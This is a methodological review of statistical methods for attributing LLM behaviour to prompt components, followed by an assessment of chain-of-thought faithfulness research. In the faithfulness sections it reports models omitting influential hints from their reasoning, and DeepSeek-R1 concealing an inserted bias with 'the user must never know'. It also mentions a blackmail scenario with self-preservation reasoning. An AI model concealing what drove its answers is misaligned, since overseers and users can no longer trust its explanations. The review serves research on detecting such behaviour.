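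Testing whether reasoning helps produce the name requires comparing names written with and without it, as Xu and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. The model identified 49.3% of the subjects when it answered directly and 53.5% when it first wrote about 149 words of reasoning. The reasoning corrected 29 answers but made 20 correct ones wrong. The 4.2-percentage-point gain has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from zero to more than ten points. The test also covered only one model and used prompts that mostly depend on knowing a fact.

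## Several prompt components at once, and sampling noise

A working prompt may contain a system instruction, retrieved documents, worked examples and a plan, and a researcher may want to know how much each contributes. The simplest method is leave-one-out ablation, which removes each component in turn, puts it back and records the change. Let v(S) be the rate of a behaviour when the prompt contains only the components in the set S, and let N be the full set. The score of component i is then

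LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

The method needs only one extra condition per component. It works if the components act independently, but its results are misleading when the components duplicate or depend on each other.

### When either component is enough, and when both are needed

Suppose a prompt contains two documents, A and B, and the model gives the correct answer at these invented rates:

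| Documents in the prompt | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A only | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B only | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Either document is enough if, for example, both state the same fact. Removing only A then changes nothing because B still supplies the fact, and vice versa. Leave-one-out therefore gives each document a score of zero, although together they raise the rate by 0.60.

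The model needs both documents if A names a novel's author, B gives the author's birthplace, and the question asks where the novel's author was born. Removing either one lowers the rate from 0.80 to 0.20. Leave-one-out assigns the whole effect of 0.60 to each document, so the scores add up to 1.20, twice the real total.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids both problems by averaging over every order in which one could add the components:

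φ(i) = Σ_S [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where d is the number of components and the sum runs over every set S that lacks i. With two documents there are only two orders. If either is enough, A adds 0.60 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, for an average of 0.30. If both are needed, A adds nothing when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, which also averages 0.30.

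Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but here they are the same when either document alone is enough as when both are needed. Someone who wants to shorten the prompt can drop one document in the first case but not in the second. The full table from a factorial design, which tests every combination of components, distinguishes the two cases because the interaction term is −0.60 in the first and +0.60 in the second.

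Testing every combination of d components takes 2^d conditions, or 1,024 for ten components. Adding each component alone to an otherwise empty prompt and removing each one from the full prompt takes fewer conditions, 22 for ten components. A component that has a large effect alone but none when removed probably has a duplicate, and one with the opposite pattern probably depends on another component. This method can miss more complicated patterns, such as when any two of three documents are enough.

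### A factorial design that corrected an explanation

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) nearly published a wrong explanation in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* because two factors had changed together. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Korean model a company policy, a list of tools and a customer's request. The model had to choose one of seven actions, such as answering, calling a tool or refusing, and give its choice as either a JSON object or a single token.

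On 300 test items, accuracy was 85.3% with JSON and 70.7% with the single token, so the format seemed to be worth almost 15 points. But the model had reasoned before writing the JSON and not before choosing the single token. Han and colleagues therefore ran all four combinations:

| | JSON object | Single token |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| With reasoning | 85.3% | 88.0% |

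They had first compared the bottom-left cell with the top-right one. In the full table, reasoning adds about 15 points with JSON and 17 with the single token. Without reasoning, the estimated difference between the formats is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.3 to +4.0 points.

The 2.7-point difference between the formats with reasoning is harder to interpret because each format had its own instruction, which the model read before it reasoned. Han and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the format by holding the reasoning trace fixed, but found that the instruction had changed the trace. The difference is therefore a total effect of the instruction, and may have little to do with the format of the answer.

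### Fitting a simple model to random ablations

A factorial design is impossible when the components are the sentences of a long document, since 98 sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effect of each sentence from a small random sample of combinations. Their method has four steps:

1. Have the model write a response with the full document in its context.
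2. Delete a random set of sentences, with each sentence having an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability p that the model would write the original response after the shortened document.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then fit a linear model to the results.

The linear model is

log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + Σ_i w_i · v_i,

where v_i is 1 if sentence i stayed in and 0 if it did not. The weight w_i is the sentence's score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so they use a fitting method called LASSO, which sets most weights to exactly zero. This is why a few ablations can be enough. For a document of 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica, they used 32. Two sentences turned out to matter, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each.

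With 32 ablations, the method matched or beat leave-one-out, which needs a separate run for every sentence, on three datasets and two models. It also gave the highest score to a planted malicious instruction more than 95% of the time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues credit the general technique to earlier researchers, who had used it to trace predictions to input features and training examples. A successor, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), trains one model to predict the effects of ablations from attention, so scoring a new text doesn't require new ablations.

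Like Shapley values, a linear model can hide whether either document is enough or both are needed. Fitted to the rates in the two-document table, it gives A and B equal weights in both cases, and the difference appears only in its errors. With both documents present, it predicts a rate of 0.95 if either is enough and 0.65 if both are needed, while the true rate is 0.80 in each case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues check their predictions with a rank correlation, which would be 0.82 in both cases and might not raise suspicion. A better check is to add a term for each pair of high-scoring sentences, v_i · v_j, and see whether the fit improves.

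The method scores each statement while holding fixed everything the model wrote before it. For a final answer that follows a reasoning trace, the weights therefore estimate only direct effects. A sentence that shaped the trace could score close to zero because the trace already repeats what it contributed.

### What five samples can show

ContextCite calculates the probability of a fixed response, so the only randomness comes from the choice of ablations. To measure the total effect, a researcher has to let the model write a new trace each time and count the answers, which adds sampling noise.

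Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, count answers in this way to test whether models can predict their own behaviour. In one task, a model has to say which of three prompt components would change its answer most if removed. In their worked example, the question is how many hours Kalinda and her mother need to finish a 360-piece puzzle if they place four and two pieces per minute respectively. The prompt then includes an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculated one.

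Claude Opus 4.7 ignored that request and answered "1" in all five samples. Zeng and colleagues then removed the components one at a time and sampled five more answers for each. Removing the puzzle's size and the working speeds changed one answer. Removing the requirement to answer in hours changed all five, mostly to 60, and removing the request for a smaller number changed none. The requirement to answer in hours therefore had the most influence, but the model had predicted that the request for a smaller number would.

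Zero changes in five samples may look like evidence of no effect, but it is weak evidence. If removing a component changes the answer with probability p, the chance of seeing no change in five samples is (1 − p)⁵. This falls to 5% only when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 45% (one-sided 95% bound). Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 samples without a change.

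In the puzzle example, the conclusion about the requirement to answer in hours is still reasonable, because five changes in five samples imply a rate of at least 55% by the same calculation. The conclusion is less secure in another example, where three added instructions were supposed to differ in how likely they were to make the model refuse a question about steroids. An instruction to answer in JSON produced one refusal in five samples and the other two produced none, so the JSON instruction counted as the most influential because of a single response.

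For their comparison of 18 models, Zeng and colleagues used only one sample per prompt and accepted any of the tied components as correct. They requested temperature 0, but some providers require temperature 1 when a model reasons, so another run could give different labels. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, but the label for any one question remains unreliable.

Their measure of how often answers flip has a further complication. It compares each of K answers to the original prompt, a_i, with each of K answers to the edited prompt, b_j:

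flip rate = (1/K²) · Σ_i Σ_j 1[a_i ≠ b_j],

where 1[…] is 1 if the answers differ and 0 otherwise. The result can be well above zero even if the edit has no effect. For example, if a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time under both prompts, two independent answers will differ 32% of the time. A researcher needs to measure the same rate between two sets of answers to the original prompt and use it as the baseline.

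### How many samples a comparison needs

For two rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent samples needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Telling a rate of 50% from one of 60% takes

n = 7.85 · (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

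samples per condition, or 770 in total. Halving the difference roughly quadruples these numbers.

Detecting an interaction takes more samples than detecting a single component's effect, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and all four cells contribute noise. If three cells have a rate of 50% and the fourth has 60%, detecting the ten-point interaction takes about 780 samples per cell, or about 3,100 in total. That is twice as many per cell as detecting a ten-point difference between two cells. An experiment just large enough to detect a component's effect is therefore too small to show that another component changes that effect by the same amount.

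### Questions as pairs and as clusters

Testing both prompts on the same questions usually makes a comparison more precise. Suppose a model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly with one prompt and 120 of 200 with another. If each prompt was tested on a different set of questions, the ten-point difference has a standard error of 4.9 points. If both were tested on the same questions, and the second prompt corrected 30 wrong answers but made 10 right answers wrong, the standard error is only 3.1 points, because the 160 questions with the same result under both prompts don't add noise to the difference.

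Repeated samples of one question are less informative than samples of different questions. If m samples come from each question and ρ is the correlation between results on the same question, the effective number of samples is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ].

With 20 questions, 20 samples of each and ρ = 0.5, the 400 answers give only about as much information as 38 independent ones. Using the same questions for both prompts cancels out differences in difficulty, but not differences in how strongly each question responds to the change. For a fixed total number of answers, using more questions with fewer samples each is therefore usually better. To support a claim about one particular question, however, the researcher needs repeated samples of that question.

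A confidence interval should reflect this clustering. Han and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly drawing test items at random, with replacement, and keeping all results for an item together. But their results also varied between training runs. To compare two sets of training data, they trained the model three times on each. One set raised the share of required tool calls the model got right by 9.9 points on average, but the three gains were 22.9, 5.9 and 0.8 points. The interval excluded zero but accounted only for variation between items, so they reported the three gains alongside it.

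### Many comparisons

A researcher who tests each of a document's 98 sentences separately at the 5% level should expect about five significant results even if no sentence has an effect. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, faced this problem when testing whether changes to a model's internal activations make its responses more or less empathetic. The study made 54 comparisons across models, types of empathy and intervention strengths, so about three would be significant by chance if there were no real effects.

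Jisun used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p_(k) ≤ 0.05 · k / 54.

All results up to that point count as significant. On average, this keeps false positives to at most 5% of the significant results. Of the 36 comparisons involving a strengthened or weakened pattern of activations, seven remained significant, and all seven concerned emotional warmth rather than understanding another person's experience.

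Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help if a researcher tries several definitions of the outcome and reports only one. Han and colleagues scored tool use in three defensible ways, and the estimated benefit of one set of training data was 2.8, 9.9 or 15.7 points depending on the definition. Before scoring the test, they had chosen the definition that gives 9.9.

### Choosing cases by their results

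Suppose a researcher tests a hint towards B on 1,000 questions, sampling one answer to each with the hint and one without. The hint has no effect, and the model picks B 20% of the time with or without it. On about 160 questions, the model will pick B with the hint and something else without it. If the researcher keeps only these questions, the hint will seem to have worked every time. On about as many questions, the model will pick B without the hint and something else with it, but the researcher has discarded those.

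Even when a hint has a real effect, the cases where the answer flipped show only how the hint operates when it succeeds, as with the 40 questions in the transplant experiment. Zeng and colleagues create a similar sample when they build training data. Another model proposes an edit to a prompt and, if the answer does not change as intended, revises the edit until it works or the model gives up. This is a sensible way to collect examples, but the share of flips in the resulting data cannot be used to estimate how often edits change answers.

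Taking several samples per question doesn't remove the problem if the researcher uses the same samples to choose questions and to measure the effect. With five answers per condition and the same ineffective hint, about 111 of the 1,000 questions will show B at least 40 percentage points more often with the hint, and the average apparent effect on these questions will be 44 points. New samples from the same questions will show an average effect of zero, because the researcher selected the questions for their chance variation (regression to the mean). The researcher can avoid this by choosing questions with one set of samples and measuring the effect with another.

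Small pilot studies often overestimate effects for the same reason, since researchers tend to follow up the largest results. In Jisun's study, one effect on a seven-point empathy scale fell from 1.38 points with 8 prompts to 0.62 with 50, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Another shrank from −0.53 with 15 prompts to −0.40 with 50. Jisun reports the result from the largest sample in each case.

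### Adjusting for something the intervention changed

The effect of −0.40 came from Gemma-2-9b. Jisun removed a pattern of activations associated with understanding another person's experience, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then gave the model's responses lower scores for this kind of empathy. The responses also became shorter, falling from an average of 100 words to 66. The judge might simply prefer longer responses, so Jisun fitted a regression of the form

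score = α_prompt + β · removed + γ · length,

where "removed" is 1 for responses written without the pattern and α_prompt allows each prompt its own average score. The estimated effect, β, shrank from −0.40 to −0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The intervention itself made the responses shorter, so we can't conclude that −0.13 is the true effect and the rest is an artefact of length. If the intervention shortened responses by making the model leave out a sentence about the person's situation, that omission also made them less empathetic, and adjusting for length removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. The adjusted figure estimates the direct effect, which is the part that doesn't act through length, and even that requires assuming that nothing else influences both length and score. Jisun therefore treats length as a possible mediator and says that the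 adjustment can't rule out other changes in the responses, such as how specific they are.

Changing the measurement is more informative here. Jisun also scored the responses with a classifier that reads only the first 64 tokens, so extra length does little to raise the score directly. On the classifier's scale from 0 to 2, the effect was −0.20 before the adjustment and −0.19 after. This suggests that the judge's tendency to score longer responses higher does not fully explain the effect, although the classifier detects only coarse differences in this kind of empathy.

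The same mistake is possible in prompt experiments. A researcher who compares only traces of equal length, or only traces that omit a hint, is selecting on something the hint may have changed. Grouping prompts by something measured before the intervention, such as whether an image generator could already name the subject, avoids this problem.

### Rewording the surrounding prompt

An effect can also depend on how the fixed parts of the prompt are worded. Han and colleagues could test this because they built each item from a list of facts, such as whether the request was prohibited and how many tools it needed. A program calculated the correct action from these facts, and a language model then wrote the policy and the customer's request. Other models could therefore write new texts for the same facts without changing the correct answers.

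With the original texts, the output format seemed to affect one kind of decision. Without reasoning, the model correctly decided to call exactly one tool in 62.9% of the 89 cases that required it when it answered with a single token, and in 50.6% when it answered in JSON. The difference was 12.4 points (interval 4.5 to 20.2). With the new texts, it was 2.6 points (interval −5.3 to 10.5).

The new texts covered only 248 of the 300 items, because the others failed quality checks, and those 248 were somewhat easier. Using easier items doesn't explain the change, because the original texts still produced a 10.5-point difference on the same 248. Han and colleagues conclude that the effect came from the original wording.

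The effect did not replicate in their data, but that doesn't establish that the wording made the difference. Establishing that would require an interaction test showing that 10.5 and 2.6 differ by more than chance. Judging by the two intervals, the 7.9-point difference has a standard error of about 5.7 if the estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Either way, the original result is not good evidence for a general effect of the format. By contrast, the benefit of reasoning with the single token was 17.3 points in the original texts and 21.8 in the new ones, so it doesn't depend on one set of texts.

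More samples with the same wording can't solve this problem. If an effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of σ_w, and a researcher tests W wordings, the squared standard error is roughly

SE² ≈ σ_w²/W + σ²/n,

where σ²/n is the noise from a limited number of independent samples. If σ_w is five points, an experiment with one wording has a standard error of at least five points as an estimate of the general effect, however large n is. With ten wordings, this part falls to 1.6 points. Each wording should appear in every condition, so that differences between wordings cancel out in the comparison.

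A second wording can also show how large a difference must be before it needs explaining. To test whether their Korean-trained model did worse on English texts, Han and colleagues compared its accuracy on the same items in English, in the original Korean, and in a second Korean wording. With reasoning, accuracy was 0.8 points lower in English than in the original Korean, and 0.5 points lower in the reworded Korean. They had decided in advance to call a difference a language effect only if it was at least twice as large as the change from rewording the Korean, and the English difference was not.

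## Whether an effect of the text makes it a true explanation

With enough samples and several wordings, a researcher can establish that an intermediate text changes a model's output. This doesn't establish that the text explains the output. People who call a reasoning trace faithful may have any of four claims in mind:

- The text changes the output.
- The output needs the text.
- The text describes how the model computed the output.
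- The text mentions everything that influenced the output.

Each claim can be true when the next one is false. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time without a trace and 95% of the time with one. The trace changes the output, but the model usually doesn't need it. On the equation problems that Brauer and colleagues used, DeepSeek V3 often needed the filler after the question, but the filler was a row of dots, which doesn't describe a calculation. Or suppose a model adds up a bill, gets 76, and adds it up again because the prompt hints that the total is 86. If the trace lists both additions but not the hint, it describes the calculation accurately but omits something that influenced it.

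The reverse inferences don't hold either. Minutes written after a meeting can describe a decision accurately without having affected it. A trace can also mention something that made little difference, as the self-preservation sentences in the blackmail scenario may have. Strictly speaking, faithfulness is the claim about description, but most tests check one of the other claims.

### The argument from unmentioned hints

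The best-known evidence against faithfulness comes from experiments with hints. A researcher adds a hint to the prompt, finds the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer, and reads the traces. If a trace gives other reasons and never mentions the hint, the researcher concludes that the trace is unfaithful, because it omits something that helped cause the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this test to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They biased models on difficult reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard, using cues such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the labelled answers of the worked examples. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the cues in their explanations.

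Chen, Benton and colleagues later tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions.

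Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions for each model. In about 36,000 hinted runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The share of those 10,276 runs in which the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Even the lowest rate is slightly above the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues had found for DeepSeek-R1, one of the 12 models.

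Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers decide what counts as a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) notes that Chen, Benton and colleagues used a different prompt, model version and classifier. It also compares three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. Young reports that the classifiers' overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, agreement between classifiers fell as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

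The acknowledgement rate also depends on which part of the output is searched. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but 28.6% of their final replies. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the reply. But replies are usually shorter than the thinking, and a keyword search can also count passages that mention a hint only to dismiss it.

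How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models acknowledged leaked answers only 1–3% of the time and suggestions that invite agreement 17–47% of the time. For correct hints written as equations, the rate was often above 80%. A model can simply repeat a leaked answer, but it has to work through an equation, so the equation is likely to appear in the trace anyway. A high rate may therefore show only that the hint was a useful step in the calculation.

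The test also assumes that the hint caused every switch. If an answer would have changed without the hint, the trace is right to omit it, but the test counts the trace as unfaithful.

### Omission or false description?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. Calling it unfaithful is justified only if a faithful trace would mention every important influence. But a network spreads its computation over many layers and tokens, and a short text has to leave most of that out.

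Zaman and Srivastava found that, on their three small models, at least 80% of the traces that went with a switched answer omitted the hint. They put these traces through two other tests. In the filler test, a trace passed if replacing it with "..." changed the answer. More than 20% passed in many settings, and up to 60% did for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the black-squares hint. In the unlearning test, they trained the model to forget the content of one step and checked whether its answer without a trace then changed. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at least half of the traces that could be tested passed on every dataset and hint. The results of the two tests didn't match closely, since gemma-3-4b-it did better on the filler test and worse on the unlearning test.

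These results show that many traces that omit a hint still contain something that matters for the answer. This doesn't contradict the hint test, because the two tests concern different claims. Replacing a trace with dots tests whether the output depends on the text, and it can depend on a text that leaves out another influence. Unlearning comes closer to testing whether the trace accurately describes the model's reasoning, since it checks whether the model relies on a step's content even when it doesn't write the step down. However, a trace passes if any one of its steps matters, so longer traces have more chances to pass. Making the model forget one fact may also disturb others.

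Zaman and Srivastava also tested incompleteness by repeated sampling. They reasoned that if a trace leaves out the hint because it is a compressed account, another trace for the same question might include it. They sampled 128 traces per question, kept the n traces that led to the hinted answer, counted the c traces among them that mentioned the hint, and calculated

faithful@k = E[1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

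where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n, and E is the average over questions. This is the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, it reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. With the metadata and black-squares hints, it hardly rose for any of the three.

A model can score 0.9 even if it rarely mentions the hint. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but someone who read a single trace would miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if the mentions were occasional luck, the score would rise in a similar way for every kind of hint. But if a kind of hint had only a 0.1% chance of being mentioned per trace, its score would still be only 1.6% at k = 16, and its curve would look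 flat. The different curves may therefore reflect only how often a model mentions each kind of hint. Drawing more traces also doesn't raise the length limit for any single trace, so the experiment can't show that a tight limit caused the omissions.

The automatic judge is another weakness. Zaman and Srivastava report that only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and that it found 31% of the real ones. Repeated sampling makes a false alarm more likely, since a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of traces would wrongly flag at least one of 16 traces about 56% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held. This check doesn't cover the result from repeated sampling.

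The conceptual objection still holds despite these problems. An omitted hint doesn't prove that the reasons in the trace are false, and their mediation experiment found that such traces can carry part of the hint's effect. But carrying part of the effect doesn't make the reasons true. When the model claimed that electricity needs an "open" path, this claim may have affected its answer, but it would still mislead a reader about why the model preferred "open" to "closed". For someone checking whether a model is following improper hints, an incomplete trace can be as unhelpful as a false one.

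### Reasons that researchers put into the trace

Hao and colleagues inserted their sentence about avoiding Einstein, or another expected item, instead of looking for an influence that the trace omits. They then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" The reason stated in the hint was hatred of humans in the extreme versions and something milder in the plausible ones, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name.

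Without an inserted hint, more than 99% of the lists included the expected item.

| Model and inserted hint | Lists that still included the item | Explanations that disclosed the hint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

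The inserted text clearly changed the lists. The experiment compared the two hints only with inserting nothing, not with inserting neutral text, but extra text alone is unlikely to lower the rate by 56 to 93 percentage points. A more serious problem is that each hint combines an order to omit the item with a reason for omitting it. Testing the order without a reason, and a remark about Einstein without an order, would separate their effects. If the order alone had the same effect, "I hate humans" would not be the cause of the omission, and a model that did not give it as the reason would not be concealing the cause.

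The disclosure rates may also be too low. Hao and colleagues first describe asking the follow-up question only when the model had omitted the item, but later report 30,000 follow-ups, one for every list written after an insertion. If these included lists that contained the item, the model had no omission to explain there. For DeepSeek-R1 with the plausible hint, the disclosure rate could then be as high as 63% of actual omissions instead of 35.3%. With the extreme hint it would rise only from 5.1% to about 7%, so disclosure of extreme reasons would be low either way.

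The printed conversations include a system prompt telling the model that its thinking is private and that the user can't see it without permission. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 writes that it can't reveal its bias and that "the user must never know". This is good evidence that, in that case, the model had access to the inserted reason and kept it from the user. If the main experiment used the same system prompt, the models may have been following an instruction about confidentiality. Removing that instruction, or telling the models that the user can read their thinking, would test this.

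Hao and colleagues also measured Qwen3-8B's activations while it gave its explanations. The activations aligned more closely with a direction associated with sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, than with directions for dishonesty or evil. A polite answer to a critical question might produce the same pattern, so linking it to concealment would require the same measurements for explanations that did disclose the hint.

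In this experiment, the reason appeared openly in the trace but not in the later explanation. Low disclosure is therefore a reason to distrust what a model says about its earlier answers, but it doesn't show that the original trace was unfaithful.

### The view that reasoning is mainly latent

So far, the dispute has been about how well the trace describes the reasoning. Wang argues that researchers should not treat the trace as the main object of study in the first place. The argument compares three hypotheses about why intermediate computation helps:

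- Latent reasoning (H1): the important steps take place in the model's hidden states, and the trace reports or influences only some of them.
- Surface reasoning (H2): the important steps are in the words of the trace.
- Generic computation (H0): additional computation provides most of the benefit, whatever form it takes.

Each hypothesis has some support. Filler can raise accuracy, as H0 predicts. In systems that pass a written program to a solver, the answer has to depend on the text, as H2 predicts. For H1, Wang cites studies in which researchers could predict from hidden states whether an answer would be correct, before the model had written the relevant reasoning, and others in which changing a few internal features improved reasoning when the model wrote no trace. Wang also counts unfaithful traces as evidence against H2. This evidence is weaker if many of these traces are just incomplete,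 although an incomplete trace would fit the idea that the text reports only some of the hidden steps.

To decide between the hypotheses, Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Baseline |
| Change the relevant content of the trace | Tests the effect of the words |
| Change the trace without that content, using the same computation | Control for the words |
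| Change the relevant hidden states | Tests the effect of latent reasoning |
| Make a matched change to other hidden states | Control for disturbing the network |
| Add computation only | Tests generic computation |

The researcher also measures whether the model commits to an answer first in its hidden states or in its text. H2 gains support if changing the words has an effect that the matched text doesn't have. H1 gains support if changing the relevant hidden states has a larger effect than the matched disturbance. If added computation produces most of the same gains, H0 is the better explanation. Wang says that repeated results in favour of H2 or H0 under matched computation could overturn the preference for H1.

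Wang's own experiments favour different hypotheses on different tasks. With total computation matched, latent methods did best on the GSM8K word problems, by 1.9 percentage points, text-based methods did best on HotpotQA, by 2.3, and methods that added computation did best on competition mathematics, by 3.4. No approach clearly won on a set of programming problems. On the word problems, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant hidden states did 4.9 points less harm than removing those states while preserving the text. On HotpotQA, corrupting the text did 1.9 points more harm than removing the states.

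These margins are small, and the HotpotQA set-up favoured text by design because it made the visible plan part of the procedure for retrieving evidence. A deeper problem is that matching computation doesn't make the interventions equally strong. It isn't obvious how large a change to the hidden states corresponds to changing one number in a trace. The trace and the hidden states are also not independent, because the model produces each word from its hidden states, and that word then affects later states. Wang presents H1 as a default working hypothesis, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

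### Patching activations at the trace

A researcher can intervene inside the model without changing any words. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) do this with activation patching. They run one prompt with reasoning and one without, then copy activations from the second run into the first at the reasoning tokens. If this makes the reference answer less probable, the original activations at those tokens were helping to produce it.

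Any patch may disturb the network, so they also patch the same number of random tokens outside the reasoning. Let D_trace and D_control be the resulting drops in the log-probability of the answer, with negative values set to zero. At each layer, their chain-of-thought mediation index is

CMI = max(0, D_trace − D_control) / (D_trace + D_control),

apart from small thresholds that prevent division by very small numbers. The index is 0 when patching the reasoning does no more damage than the control patch, and 1 when only patching the reasoning does damage.

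Because the index is a ratio, it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5, and so do drops of 0.006 and 0.002. In the first case, patching the reasoning cuts the answer's probability by almost half, and in the second by less than 1%.

On 20 StrategyQA questions, the average index over all layers ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. It was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for the larger phi-4, and in most models the effect was limited to a few layers. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't make a model rely more on its reasoning text, but training it to reason may. Phi-4-mini-reasoning and phi-4 also differ in size and depth, so comparing one model before and after such training would be a better test. The published table gives phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B identical values in every column, which suggests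 a copying error.

The index also varied widely between problems. For the dialogue model DialoGPT-large, it ranged from 0 to 0.868 across 20 GSM8K problems and was exactly 0 on five of them. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call cases near zero "bypass", meaning the model reaches its answer without relying on the visible reasoning.

Several features of the experiment make this interpretation doubtful. The tested models did not write the reasoning, which for StrategyQA consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence supplied with the dataset. On ten questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the index was close to zero, but the "reasoning" in those prompts was only the sentence "Let's think step by step", so there was no rationale for the model to bypass.

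The patches are hard to interpret because the two prompts have different lengths. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues copy activations between tokens with the same position number. The position where the reasoning starts in the longer prompt falls on the answer line in the shorter one, so the patch may bring in information about the answer. The shorter prompt can also end well before the reasoning does, which leaves the later reasoning tokens without a counterpart.

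The control is also flawed, because both prompts begin with the same question and the model processes text from left to right. The activations at the question tokens are therefore the same in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. The more control tokens come from the question, the less the control disturbs the network and the higher the index. Aligning the tokens and using another piece of reasoning of the same length as the source would avoid both problems.

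Even a well-controlled index of zero would not show that the model bypassed the reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that attention in the early layers can move information from the reasoning to later tokens. Patching the reasoning tokens in a later layer then has no effect, even though the model has already used their content.

### Concepts shared with a direct answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ask whether a model uses the same internal concepts when it answers directly as when it answers after a trace. They use a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They treat each feature as a concept. They apply the same autoencoder to both runs at the point where the model gives its answer, find the concepts active in both, and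 remove them from the run without a trace. The measure is the fall in the probability of the answer,

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removing the shared concepts).

The controls here are stronger than in the patching experiment. On five models and four datasets, removing shared concepts usually lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of unshared concepts. This held even when Wang and colleagues chose unshared concepts whose removal changed the activations by the same amount. A large overlap between the two runs hardly predicted a large causal effect, so counting shared concepts can't replace removing them as a test of their effect.

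The meaning of the shared concepts is less certain. Wang and colleagues use only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without the trace, so at the point of answering, both runs may contain a concept that just represents that answer, such as "option B". Removing it would lower the probability of B even if the model had reached B in a completely different way in each run. Testing earlier tokens, or comparing traces that reach the same answer by different methods, would help separate the answer from the reasoning that led to it.

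A case study also found that some concepts that mattered for the answer did not appear in the trace. As with unmentioned hints, this shows that a trace can be incomplete. To test whether the statements in a trace are accurate, a researcher would have to start from a particular one. If the statement is that the model multiplied 12 by 2, for example, the researcher could look for an internal representation of 24, change it to the representation of 26, and check whether the later steps and the answer change as they should.
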